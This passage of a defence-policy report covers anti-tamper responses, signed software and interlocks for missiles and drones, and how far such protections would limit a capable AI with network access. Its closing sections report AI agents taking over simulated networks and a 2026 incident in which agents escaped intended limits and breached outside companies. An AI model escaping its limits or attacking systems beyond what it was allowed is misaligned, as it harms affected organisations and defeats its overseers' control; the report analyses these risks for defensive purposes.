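| Logging | Records that somebody opened the housing, and keeps working | Nothing to undo; a technician inspects the missile and clears the record |
| Locking | Refuses to start | Whoever holds the unlock code, possibly the unit that has the missile |
| Erasing keys (zeroization) | Can no longer decrypt its software | A depot or the manufacturer, if somebody kept a copy of the key |
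| Disabling | Blows a fuse or damages a part it needs | A factory or well-equipped depot, by replacing the part |
| Physical destruction | Wrecks the chip that holds the secrets | Nobody; the owner needs a new chip or a new seeker |

A milder response is not always easier to reverse. If the missile held the only copy of a key, erasing it is as permanent as destroying the chip, whereas a depot with spare parts might replace a blown component in an afternoon.

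The best response for the owner also depends on the attacker. Against a foreign laboratory, the response should be irreversible, because a laboratory with enough time may get past a lock. Against somebody who wants the missile to fail in battle, the Army would prefer a response that a sergeant can reverse in the field. Designers have to choose before they know which attacker the missile will face.

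### How sensitive should the trigger be?

A hard knock, a failing battery or a careless technician can produce the same readings on a tamper sensor as a laboratory attack. A sensitive trigger will therefore disable some working missiles by mistake, but a careful laboratory may be able to stay below the threshold of an insensitive one.

Suppose the Army owns 1,000 missiles and can choose between two settings. All the rates below are invented.

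| | Sensitive trigger | Less sensitive trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false trigger, per missile per year | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Missiles lost to false triggers | About one a year | About one every ten years |
| Chance of catching one attempt to open a missile | 99 percent | 80 percent |
| Chance that a laboratory with three missiles opens at least one undetected | 3 percent | 49 percent |

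The Army would probably choose the sensitive trigger and accept losing about 30 missiles over 30 years. But this calculation assumes that false triggers are independent, and they may not be. Missiles from the same batch contain sensors of the same age, and Cetin and colleagues found that some sensors drift as they age. If that happened in the field, the sensors in a whole batch might start to trigger falsely in the same year.

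An attacker could cause a much larger loss if software can set off the tamper response. The Army might have good reasons to allow this, for instance to clear the keys before a repair or to disable a missile that is about to fall into enemy hands. But if all the missiles take commands from the same maintenance software, an attacker who controls that software could disable all 1,000 at once. Adjusting the sensors would not help, because the command bypasses them.

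If the chance of such an attack were 1 percent a year, the average loss would be ten missiles a year, ten times the loss from false triggers. At 0.1 percent, the two losses would be equal. The average understates the danger, because losing 1,000 missiles on the first day of a war could decide a battle, while losing one a year is a maintenance cost.

### The spy plane in China

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The fullest account of what China gained is the *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, a top-secret report by the US Navy and NSA. Edward Snowden leaked the report, and it became public with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

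The crew erased the keys from sixteen encryption devices but did not destroy the devices, which stayed on the aircraft. The assessors still rated the damage to US codes as low, because designers had assumed from the start that an enemy would one day obtain such devices, and the keys normally changed every day. Within 15 hours the United States had replaced all the keys at risk except the worldwide GPS key. That one took 11 days because it had 250,000 users and nobody had replaced it worldwide before.

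The crew had much less success with the computers. Their main tool was a dull hatchet, and they used it mostly on the screens and controls within reach, leaving important processors intact. They threw one computer to the floor without damaging its hard drive, and stowed a laptop untouched in the galley. The assessors believed China copied both drives and then shattered them. Only one of the 24 crew members had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The assessors concluded the crew had time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft, and called their protection of classified material poor. CBS News reported that a separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew but recommended regular drills.

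On the EP-3, erasing keys clearly worked better than smashing equipment, and the crew's difficulties are a good argument for responses that don't depend on frightened people. But people started every response, so the case offers no evidence about false triggers or about an enemy setting off a response on purpose.

The GPS key is more relevant to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who erased the keys in a whole fleet would force the owner to do a similar mass replacement. The military finished its replacement in 11 days partly because it had learned to send out later keys in advance. An owner who had not sent out keys in advance would presumably take longer.

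### Wrong codes and nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. According to unofficial accounts, later models disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes, and it may then have to go back to the factory.

*Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, describes two related features that only some weapons have. Command disablement lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. An active protection system detects an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys those parts. Both features also appear in the department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), so the public has known for decades that some US weapons can disable themselves.

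Anyone who can enter codes can set off a lockout, so an intruder could disable a bomb without knowing the right code. The department can accept this because an unauthorised nuclear explosion would be far worse than a disabled bomb, and because very few people can get near the lock. At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon.

Neither reason applies as strongly to a conventional missile. Its misuse would be less catastrophic, an ally may keep it in an ordinary depot, and its launcher may be on a network. The nuclear example shows that a military will accept a weapon that disables itself when the stakes are high enough, but not how often such locks disable a weapon by mistake. *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, but gives no such figure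 for accidental disablement.

### Tens of thousands of modems in a morning

The best-documented example of mass disablement involved civilian equipment. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled satellite internet modems in Ukraine and across Europe. According to Viasat's own report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network used to manage the modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes.

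Accounts of the method differ somewhat. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, notes that the security company SentinelOne presented an alternative analysis. The description of *Defending KA-SAT*, a later Viasat talk at DEF CON, mentions malware on the modems. The difference matters for weapons because an attacker who has to write malware needs to understand the device, while a built-in command that erases keys would spare him most of that work.

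A factory reset could fully restore a damaged modem. Some modems received fixes over the air, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the quickest way to reconnect the others. An army could have the same trouble with missiles that had lost only their keys, if a technician had to visit each one.

The modems were consumer products, and nobody has suggested that the attackers set off a tamper response. Viasat said the attack did not affect its government users on the same satellite. The case is good evidence that an attacker can quickly disable a large fleet of devices through a trusted management channel, but it is not evidence that any US weapon has such a channel.

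### The F-35 "kill switch"

Foreign buyers worry that the seller could be the attacker. In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European media reported fears that the United States could remotely disable F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence department said nobody could block Swiss aircraft by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland could use its weapons for its own defence without anyone's consent. On 18 March the F-35 program office said "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*.

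Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reported that Portugal and Canada were reconsidering their options despite the denials. Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 of the aircraft and was under contract for the first 16.

*You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, found no evidence of a dedicated switch but argued that the United States didn't need one. Nearly all buyers depend on American spare parts and on data files, prepared in the United States, that help the aircraft avoid enemy air defences. Without them, an F-35 could fly for a while but would be easier to shoot down. Israel was the only buyer to have negotiated the right to operate outside the main support network. The United States had already used more open methods in 2019, when it expelled Turkey from the program and withheld aircraft that Turkey had paid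 for.

Anti-tamper makes this dispute harder to resolve, because a buyer who wanted to check the denial would have to examine the electronics, which anti-tamper is meant to prevent. TWZ also reported that many of the F-35's electronic boxes are sealed for export-control reasons and have to go back to designated facilities for maintenance. If a box locked itself by mistake, the buyer would probably need American help to restore it. The official replies quoted in the press dealt with remote control and did not mention tamper responses.

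Still, a secret switch would be a bad idea for the United States. An enemy who found it could use it against every F-35 that had it, perhaps including American ones, and its discovery would damage arms sales for years. Cutting off spare parts is slower but carries neither risk.

### Keeping the trigger out of reach

The most direct remedy is to wire the trigger to physical sensors and leave no way for software to fire it. An attacker would then have to reach each missile, so he might disable a few in one depot but not all 1,000. The designers would also have to ensure that software couldn't create the conditions the sensors watch for, for example by changing the chip's supply voltage. But the Army could no longer disable a missile by remote command just before an enemy captured it, and it would have to send a missile back to a workshop to correct an ageing sensor's threshold instead of updating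 the software.

Requiring two sensors to agree would sharply reduce false triggers. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year and the two were independent, the chance of both giving one in the same year would be one in a million per missile, or about one missile in 1,000 years for the whole fleet. But a laboratory would then have to fool only one sensor. If each caught 99 percent of attempts, both would catch about 98 percent. A second sensor would also take up space and power, and the two would not be independent if they shared a power supply, the weakness in the *Chypnosis* experiments. A designer could compromise by having one alarm lock the missile and two erase its keys.

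If the owner keeps copies of the keys, an erasure puts a missile out of use for a while instead of ruining it. But attackers can then try to steal the copies, which may be easier than stealing the key inside a protected chip. Exports make this worse, because the seller can't keep full secrecy while giving the buyer full independence. An ally that holds the spare keys for its own missiles can read the software that anti-tamper was supposed to hide from it. Without those keys, it has to wait for the United States after every false alarm.

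Keeping the trigger off any network would prevent an attack like the one on Viasat's modems, but technicians would have to update missiles one by one. That would slow upgrades that the Army might want to speed up in response to faster software analysis.

A cheaper measure is to send updates in batches. If the Army updated 50 missiles a week, a malicious update could disable 50 instead of 1,000 before somebody noticed. But the last batch would also get legitimate updates 19 weeks after the first. Batching also fails if the attacker can make the harmful code wait until every missile has it, so the Army would still have to inspect each update before sending it.

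## Can the same techniques protect safety interlocks from unauthorised software changes?

They can in part. Methods already common in phones and laptops can stop an armed drone from running software that its owner has not approved. But these methods don't check whether approved software is safe, so the drone will still run code containing a harmful change that someone slipped in before approval, or a mistake that nobody noticed.

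A safety interlock blocks a dangerous action until certain conditions hold. Suppose the software on an Army drone prevents it from releasing its weapon unless an operator has consented and the drone is at least 300 metres above the ground.

### From keeping a secret to keeping a rule

The Department of Defense's anti-tamper directive protects critical program information, and the interlock contains none. The Army could publish the drone's interlock rule without harm, but it needs the rule to keep working after every repair, update and attack.

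Official policy already uses "anti-tamper" in this other sense. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to have "anti-tamper mechanisms" appropriate to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do. It refers designers to a cybersecurity instruction and a safety standard but doesn't specify mechanisms. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

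Protecting an interlock from changes has one big advantage over keeping software secret, which is that the device doesn't have to contain a secret key. A missile that decrypts its own software has to carry the key, so a laboratory that has the missile also has the key. With digital signatures, the owner keeps the private key that makes signatures, and the drone carries only the public key that checks them. A laboratory could read every byte in the drone and still be unable to sign anything. Faster software analysis therefore helps an attacker less here, although it could help find a mistake in the code that checks the signatures.

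Software signatures mainly protect drones that the Army still holds. They don't help much once someone has captured a drone and wants to use it, because the captor can replace its computer with one that doesn't check signatures.

### How the drone checks its software

To sign a program, the owner first computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes. The owner then uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The drone computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

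Secure boot repeats this check at each stage of startup. The first code to run is built into the processor and cannot be updated. It checks a small program called the loader and then runs it. The loader checks the operating system, which checks the flight program containing the interlock. If one stage skips its check, nothing after it is protected. A mistake in the permanent first stage is as hard to repair as Starbleed was in Xilinx's chips. Secure boot also does not stop an attacker from altering the program in memory after the drone has started.

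Rollback protection is necessary because old signatures remain valid. Suppose version 6 of the software ignored the altitude rule whenever the altimeter failed, and version 7 fixed this. An attacker could reinstall version 6, since its signature is still genuine. To prevent this, the drone keeps a counter that the hardware only allows to increase. Once version 7 has started successfully, the counter moves to 7 and the drone refuses anything older.

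Attestation lets a ground station check what software the drone is running. As the drone starts, a protected chip records the hash of each piece of software. The ground station sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the hashes with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The ground station then compares the hashes with its approved list. Because the private key must stay secret, attestation depends on the same coatings, sensors and key storage that designers use against reverse engineers. It only detects a problem, so somebody has to act on the result.

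NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, written for computers in general, recommend protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering from them. Careless recovery design can undermine rollback protection. If the drone's spare copy is still version 6 and the counter does not apply to it, an attacker can corrupt version 7 so that the drone restores the flawed version 6.

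### Four ways to defeat the interlock

| Change | What catches it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the code on a drone in the field | Signature check during secure boot | The drone refuses to run the code |
| Somebody reinstalls version 6, with its genuine signature | Rollback counter | The drone refuses the old version |
| Somebody changes the minimum altitude in the settings from 300 metres to 0 | Nothing, unless the signature or attestation covers the settings | The approved code enforces a useless limit |
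| Somebody changes the source code before the owner signs it | None of the four controls | Every drone accepts the change |

Changes to the settings are easy to overlook because the code stays the same. Designers may keep the altitude in a separate file so commanders can adjust it for different missions. If the owner signs that file too, the drone will reject an altered one, but every legitimate adjustment then needs a new signature. A simpler solution is to put a lowest permitted value, say 150 metres, in the signed code. Commanders could still choose any higher number, and an attacker who changed the settings could do only limited harm. Attestation would also reveal the change if the chip hashed the settings and the ground station knew what they should be.

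The fourth change is much harder to stop. Suppose an attacker takes over a developer's account and adds a line that treats a lost radio link as consent, which might look like a fix for dropped connections. The software goes through the normal process, and the owner signs it as version 8. The signature is genuine, each stage of secure boot passes, the version number is higher than the last, and attestation reports the hashes on the approved list.

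From then on, the controls help the attacker, because the counter stops the Army from returning to version 7 and attestation flags any drone still running it as out of date.

### The signed update that carried a backdoor

Attackers did something similar to SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages computer networks. They got into the system that built Orion and installed a program there. When a build began, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as an ordinary update from March 2020.

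Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised SolarWinds update. The attackers went further into far fewer networks, and in February 2021 the White House put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

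Checking the update's signature would not have exposed the backdoor, because SolarWinds really had released the file. Reviewing the stored source code would not have helped either, because the stored copy was clean. Somebody would have had to build the program separately from the same source and notice that the result was different. The backdoor also waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and that kind of delay makes sending updates in batches less useful.

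The Pentagon's newest software rules cover part of this problem. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires an automated, observable build process that protects software from tampering while it is built and distributed. The process must also produce a verifiable record of where the software came from. These requirements would make the SolarWinds swap harder to hide, but they would do little about the hijacked developer account, because the record would correctly show that the harmful line came from an authorised account.

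### When an AI writes the change

A signature shows who approved a program, but not whether that person understood it. When people wrote all the code, at least the author usually understood it, but with AI-written code it is possible that nobody does.

Suppose an AI changes 4,000 lines of the drone's navigation software in an afternoon. One line now measures altitude from sea level instead of from the ground. Over a plateau 1,000 metres high, a drone flying 50 metres above the ground would report 1,050 metres and pass the 300-metre test. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 20 hours to read the whole change, and a tired reviewer may sign it after two.

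MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon asked companies in February 2026 for commercial AI coding tools it could provide across the department, because its developers lacked standard access to them. Code.mil's official guidance, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, warns that software teams are deploying AI assistants and agents "at a rate that outpaces governance".

Kurt Jarvis, the chief technology officer of an Air Force software directorate, wants AI to help developers find and reuse trusted code more than he wants it to write new code, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force Software Official*. He said the Air Force's existing checks still apply to anything AI generates.

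AI may soon do some of the checking as well. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to approve vendors' software faster, and it plans to add frontier AI models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). An AI that tests code could catch the altitude mistake, but if the same model wrote the code, it may misread the altitude in the same way.

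There seems to be no public account of an AI writing an interlock for a US weapon. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 AI agents, but that these mostly do routine administrative work on unclassified networks.

The new instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and each software effort must record the models it used. Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the rules could leave personnel "on the hook" if things go badly, because developers stay fully accountable for what the AI wrote.

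These are reasonable rules, but the stricter one applies only once somebody recognises that a change is critical to safety. The altitude mistake was in the navigation software, which a program might not count as part of the interlock. The instruction's section on AI puts AI-written tests through the same review as other code, but it does not require the code and its tests to have different authors. It also exempts early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use, and by then a team may have stopped looking closely at the oldest code.

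### Moving the interlock out of reach

One stronger option is to take the interlock out of the software that people update. A small separate circuit could control power to the weapon release and supply it only when the operator has consented and the drone is high enough. The main computer then couldn't release the weapon by itself, even if all its code were malicious. Two yes-or-no conditions have only four combinations, so engineers can test them all. Sensor failures add cases, but few enough to test thoroughly.

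If the circuit gets the altitude and the operator's consent from the main computer, an attacker who compromises that computer can falsify both. The circuit needs its own altitude sensor and a consent message that it can verify itself, signed with a key that the main computer doesn't have. An attacker could still target the operator's console.

Engineers can also isolate the new software. An article in War on the Rocks proposes isolated software areas on military platforms where engineers can try out new applications with read-only access to mission data. An AI-written application that can read the drone's data but can't send it commands could contain serious errors without affecting the interlock.

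Another option is to require several signatures. The contractor and a government laboratory could each build the drone's software from the same source and compare the results. The drone would accept only updates that both had signed. This would have caught the SolarWinds swap, provided the attackers had not also broken into the second build system. It would miss the hijacked developer's line unless a signer read and understood the code.

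Two signers who rely on the same AI tool to review the code are likely to fail together, like two tamper sensors on one power supply, and the second signature would then add very little.

### The helicopter that testers could not take over

Formal verification goes further than either, because it can rule out some kinds of failure by mathematical proof. Engineers write down precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it. DARPA tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, using a small quadcopter open to all the researchers and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself.

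In 2013 DARPA's red team took over the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

The defenders then rebuilt the software around seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines that keeps programs apart. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the helicopter had a flight computer and a mission computer, which handled the camera and the link to the ground. On the mission computer, the engineers put the camera software in a sealed partition running ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws. The partition could send data to the rest of the system only through narrow channels, and other software checked that data before using it. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal proof, did most of the work.

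The red team then had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA let it start inside the camera partition, with full control there, and it still couldn't get out. In February 2017 the testers repeated the attack during a flight, with a pilot on board (DARPA says two). They used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. The testers had all the code and documentation, so this was a harder test than most real attacks would be.

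Still, the people who ran the project reported this success themselves, and the red team worked to DARPA's budget and schedule. In August 2021, DARPA brought the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference, where outsiders could attack it. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the software had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". But a conference is a shorter test than a state could attempt, and the announcement came from a participant.

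The HACMS researchers also set out the limits of the proofs. The proofs covered the operating-system core, its configuration and some of the code for passing messages, but the argument that the whole vehicle was secure remained informal. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not cover radio jamming. The method suits rules that a system can enforce by keeping its parts separate, and is less useful when a rule depends on many large programs all working correctly.

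An interlock is a good candidate for proof because it is small. Engineers could write a rule that the drone never releases a weapon without consent, and a computer could check every new version against it before anyone signed that version. The line that treated a lost link as consent would fail the check, whether it came from a hijacked account or an AI. Engineers would need to prove that the interlock follows the rule, as well as that other programs can't interfere with it. They would also have to get the rule right. If they wrote "altitude" without specifying above what, the sea-level mistake could pass even with a perfect proof.

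DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that, in a later DARPA program called PROVERS, it ran its existing software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a partition on top of seL4. The drones flew a surveillance mission in simulation, with some real hardware connected. This is useful evidence that existing drone software can run this way, but the mission did not involve weapons or an interlock.

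### What stronger locks cost

Every extra check delays fixes. Suppose an enemy finds a flaw in the drone's radio software and the Army writes a fix in two days. If a second signer then needs ten days to rebuild and review it, and testers need another 20, the fleet stays vulnerable for 32 days instead of two.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires testing of changes but also the ability to make them quickly. Changes made after initial operational testing must be tested to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features, and some may require a new test of the whole weapon. Before US forces receive an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that the Army can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

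Good separation eases this conflict. If the radio software can't affect the interlock, a radio fix can go out after a short review, and only changes to the interlock need the full process. HACMS researchers claimed that this kind of assurance can cost less than traditional testing. That may be true for a program that can reuse an existing verified core, but the estimate is the developers' own.

Without such separation, drones could lose the advantage of a lighter approval process. The War on the Rocks article argues that this process will let small unmanned platforms pull ahead of crewed ones by using AI-written software sooner. An armed drone with a consent rule needs a heavier process than the article describes, at least for the part that decides when to fire.

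Rollback protection also makes it harder to undo a bad update. The department's software instruction lists rollback and recovery among the things resilient software should provide, since a new version may turn out to be worse than the old one. A strict counter prevents the drones from returning to the old version. The Army can sign the old code again under a higher number, but the drones have to wait until it does.

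Signing also creates a private key that the owner must keep safe. If the drones accept only one public key, permanently fixed in hardware, and the Army loses the matching private key, it can never update them again. Anyone who steals the private key can sign whatever software they like. Designers can build in spare keys and a way to retire a stolen one, but these need protection too.

This problem is worst for the separate circuit, because neither an attacker nor the Army can change it remotely. If its designers had mistakenly measured altitude from sea level, the Army would have to recall every drone and replace the part. For 500 drones at two hours each, that would take 1,000 hours of work, plus shipping. In the meantime, commanders would have to ground the fleet or fly with a faulty interlock, and in a war some crews would probably bypass it by rewiring the drone.

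Designers could limit the damage by building only the rule least likely to change, such as consent, into the circuit and leaving the altitude limit in signed software. Even the consent rule may not be permanent. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the policy did change, a circuit that required consent for each shot would block a use that commanders had approved, and the Army would have to open every drone to remove it. Removing the circuits would be expensive, but nobody could remove them from the whole fleet by accident or with a single software update.

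## How far would anti-tamper limit a capable AI with network access?

Anti-tamper would severely limit an AI that had only a copy of a missile's encrypted software, but would hardly limit one that had got into the network where engineers wrote that software. In cases between these, the limit would depend mostly on where the owner keeps the keys and how much harm an attacker can do with ordinary commands.

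Very little published work connects anti-tamper with AI systems that attack over networks. Public anti-tamper policy is about people who possess the weapon, and public tests of AI attacks use ordinary computer networks. The claims below about the invented missile are therefore inferences from how the protections work, and nobody has tested them in public.

### Four positions an AI might reach

Suppose an AI reads software as well as a skilled analyst and moves through networks as well as a skilled hacker, whether a foreign state is directing it or it is doing things its operators never intended. It can't buy a missile, open a chip or attach a probe without a person's help, so it has to work through the computers and files it can reach.

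| What the AI has | Protections that still work | Protections that do not apply | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the seeker's encrypted firmware | Encryption, if the key is only inside the missile | Coatings, sensors and tamper responses | Keeping spare keys off networks |
| A remote session on the launcher | The seeker's encryption, its protected key, and signature checks on new software | Anything triggered by opening the housing | Limits on each account, separation between systems, a separate interlock, an alert crew |
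| Access to the maintenance and update chain | Signature checks and rollback counters, if the AI can't get its own code signed | Coatings and sensors | Offline signing, a second independent build, updates in small batches |
| Access to the contractor's development network | Keys that were never on that network | Encryption and obfuscation of the finished software | Separate networks, monitoring, limits on who can copy files |

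### Only the file

An AI might find the encrypted firmware on a depot's computer or an ally's server, but skill at reading code wouldn't help, because the file is unreadable without the key. A foreign laboratory with a captured missile would be better off, because it has the chip that contains the key and can search that chip for flaws, as the Starbleed researchers did with Xilinx's chips.

The file becomes readable if the key turns up somewhere else. Suppose that over the missile's life there is a 1 percent chance that a rival extracts the key from a chip, and a 20 percent chance that it steals the key from a contractor's computer. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing the key is 20.8 percent. A perfect chip would reduce it only to 20 percent, while halving the contractor's risk would reduce it to 10.9 percent. (These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever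 one risk is much larger than the other.)

Encryption can also weaken with age. In December 2026 the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. The agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Outsiders don't know what the companies found or how serious it is. US agencies said recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

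The missile's firmware is probably one of the safer targets. Manufacturers normally encrypt large files with a single secret key, while quantum computers mainly threaten the public-key methods used to exchange keys and sign files. The firmware would be exposed if its key were sent with it, encrypted with one of those methods. A missile may serve for 30 years, so somebody who copies the file now could wait for a quantum computer that can recover the key.

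### A session on the launcher

An AI that has logged in to the launcher's computer can't read the seeker's algorithm, because the launcher doesn't need it. The missile would also reject altered software. But the AI can give any order the account allows, like the attacker in the earlier example who logged in with the launcher's factory password.

Protected key storage helps in one way, by limiting how long the AI can sign false orders. Suppose the launcher has a secure chip that signs each order so that the missile can check the order is genuine. The AI can't copy the key out of the chip, but it can get the chip to sign false orders until the Army finds the intruder and closes the session. If the key were in an ordinary file, the AI could copy it and sign orders from elsewhere until the Army changed the key.

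The launcher's own software is less safe. If it runs on an ordinary computer, that computer has already decrypted it, and an AI with enough access can copy it from memory. The AI could then look for flaws that would let it gain more access, for example by sending the missile a message that the missile's software mishandles.

### The maintenance and update chain

The update chain includes everything between a programmer's finished code and the missile, and it matters a great deal which part the AI controls.

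If the AI controlled only the depot computer that loads software into missiles, the missiles would still reject altered or outdated software, because they check its signature and version number. But the AI could hold back an urgent fix while telling technicians that it had been installed. A signature check can't catch an update that never arrives, so the Army would also need attestation. The AI could also send any command the depot computer is allowed to send, including one that erases keys, if the designers provided one.

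If the AI can get its own code signed, signature checks will accept it, as they accepted the SolarWinds attackers' code. The owner can make this harder by keeping the signing key on a computer with no network connection and having a person carry each release to it, but that person also has to know what the release does.

In the same advisory, the NSA tells operators of national security systems and their suppliers to re-sign their software and firmware with newer methods, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The agency warned that the algorithms in devices whose signature check is permanently built in "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that buying without the newer protection could mean expensive hardware replacement, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's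 lattice research* (2026).

If somebody learned to forge the older signatures, an AI could deliver a malicious file without first breaking into the signing process. There is no public evidence that anyone can forge them today, but a missile designed now may still be checking the same kind of signature in the 2050s.

### What thieves took from contractors

A contractor's development network may contain the source code, test results and drawings, and perhaps the anti-tamper plan. An AI that reads the source code has no reason to attack the finished seeker. Protected keys could still stop it from running altered software on the Army's missiles, provided the signing key was not on that network.

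People have been stealing from these networks for years. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, admitted conspiring with two people in China to steal American military data between October 2008 and March 2014. Their targets included Boeing, and the data concerned fighters and the C-17 transport aircraft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*). The hackers were Chinese military officers, and Su was sentenced to 46 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*). The Register (2016) reported a claimed total of 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, on the C-17 alone.

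Protection inside the aircraft could not have prevented any of this. The conspirators never needed a C-17.

The conspirators' division of work shows what an AI could change. Su emailed advice on which people, companies and technologies to target. One of the others broke in and sent him lists of files, and Su chose which to steal. He then translated some of the stolen files from English, and the group wrote reports for its customers on what the material was worth.

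An AI could do most of these jobs much faster. At one minute per file, a person would need 10,500 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to look through 630,000 files. Su chose from lists instead, so he could easily have missed something valuable in a file with a dull name. An AI could read the files where they were and copy only the useful ones, which might be harder to notice than a theft of 65 gigabytes.

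The case is limited evidence about weapon secrets. The Justice Department described the data as sensitive and export-controlled, not as classified. The source code for a missile's seeker may well be on a classified network with no internet connection. Stolen drawings also don't supply the factory skills that China lacked when it tried to make fighter engines, although a rival that only wants a better decoy may not need those skills.

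### What AI agents have done in test networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a newer version of the same model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest range so far.

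| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
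| December | Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route in that the designers had planted | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Zero Energy is more relevant to a contractor, because it imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both successful models did original security research along the way, which AISI had not seen a model do before.

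None of the ranges had human defenders. In the April tests, a model was not penalized for setting off alerts, and in the April and May ranges it started with network access. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so a criminal using the public version would not get the same results. A state that stole a model or trained its own would not face those safeguards.

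Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points apply to defence contractors, because a large one may have a good security team while a small supplier of seeker parts may not.

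### When agents reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its AI agents escaped the intended limits, compromised the company's research infrastructure and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model did most of this. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' environments and that OpenAI had missed several warning signs beforehand.

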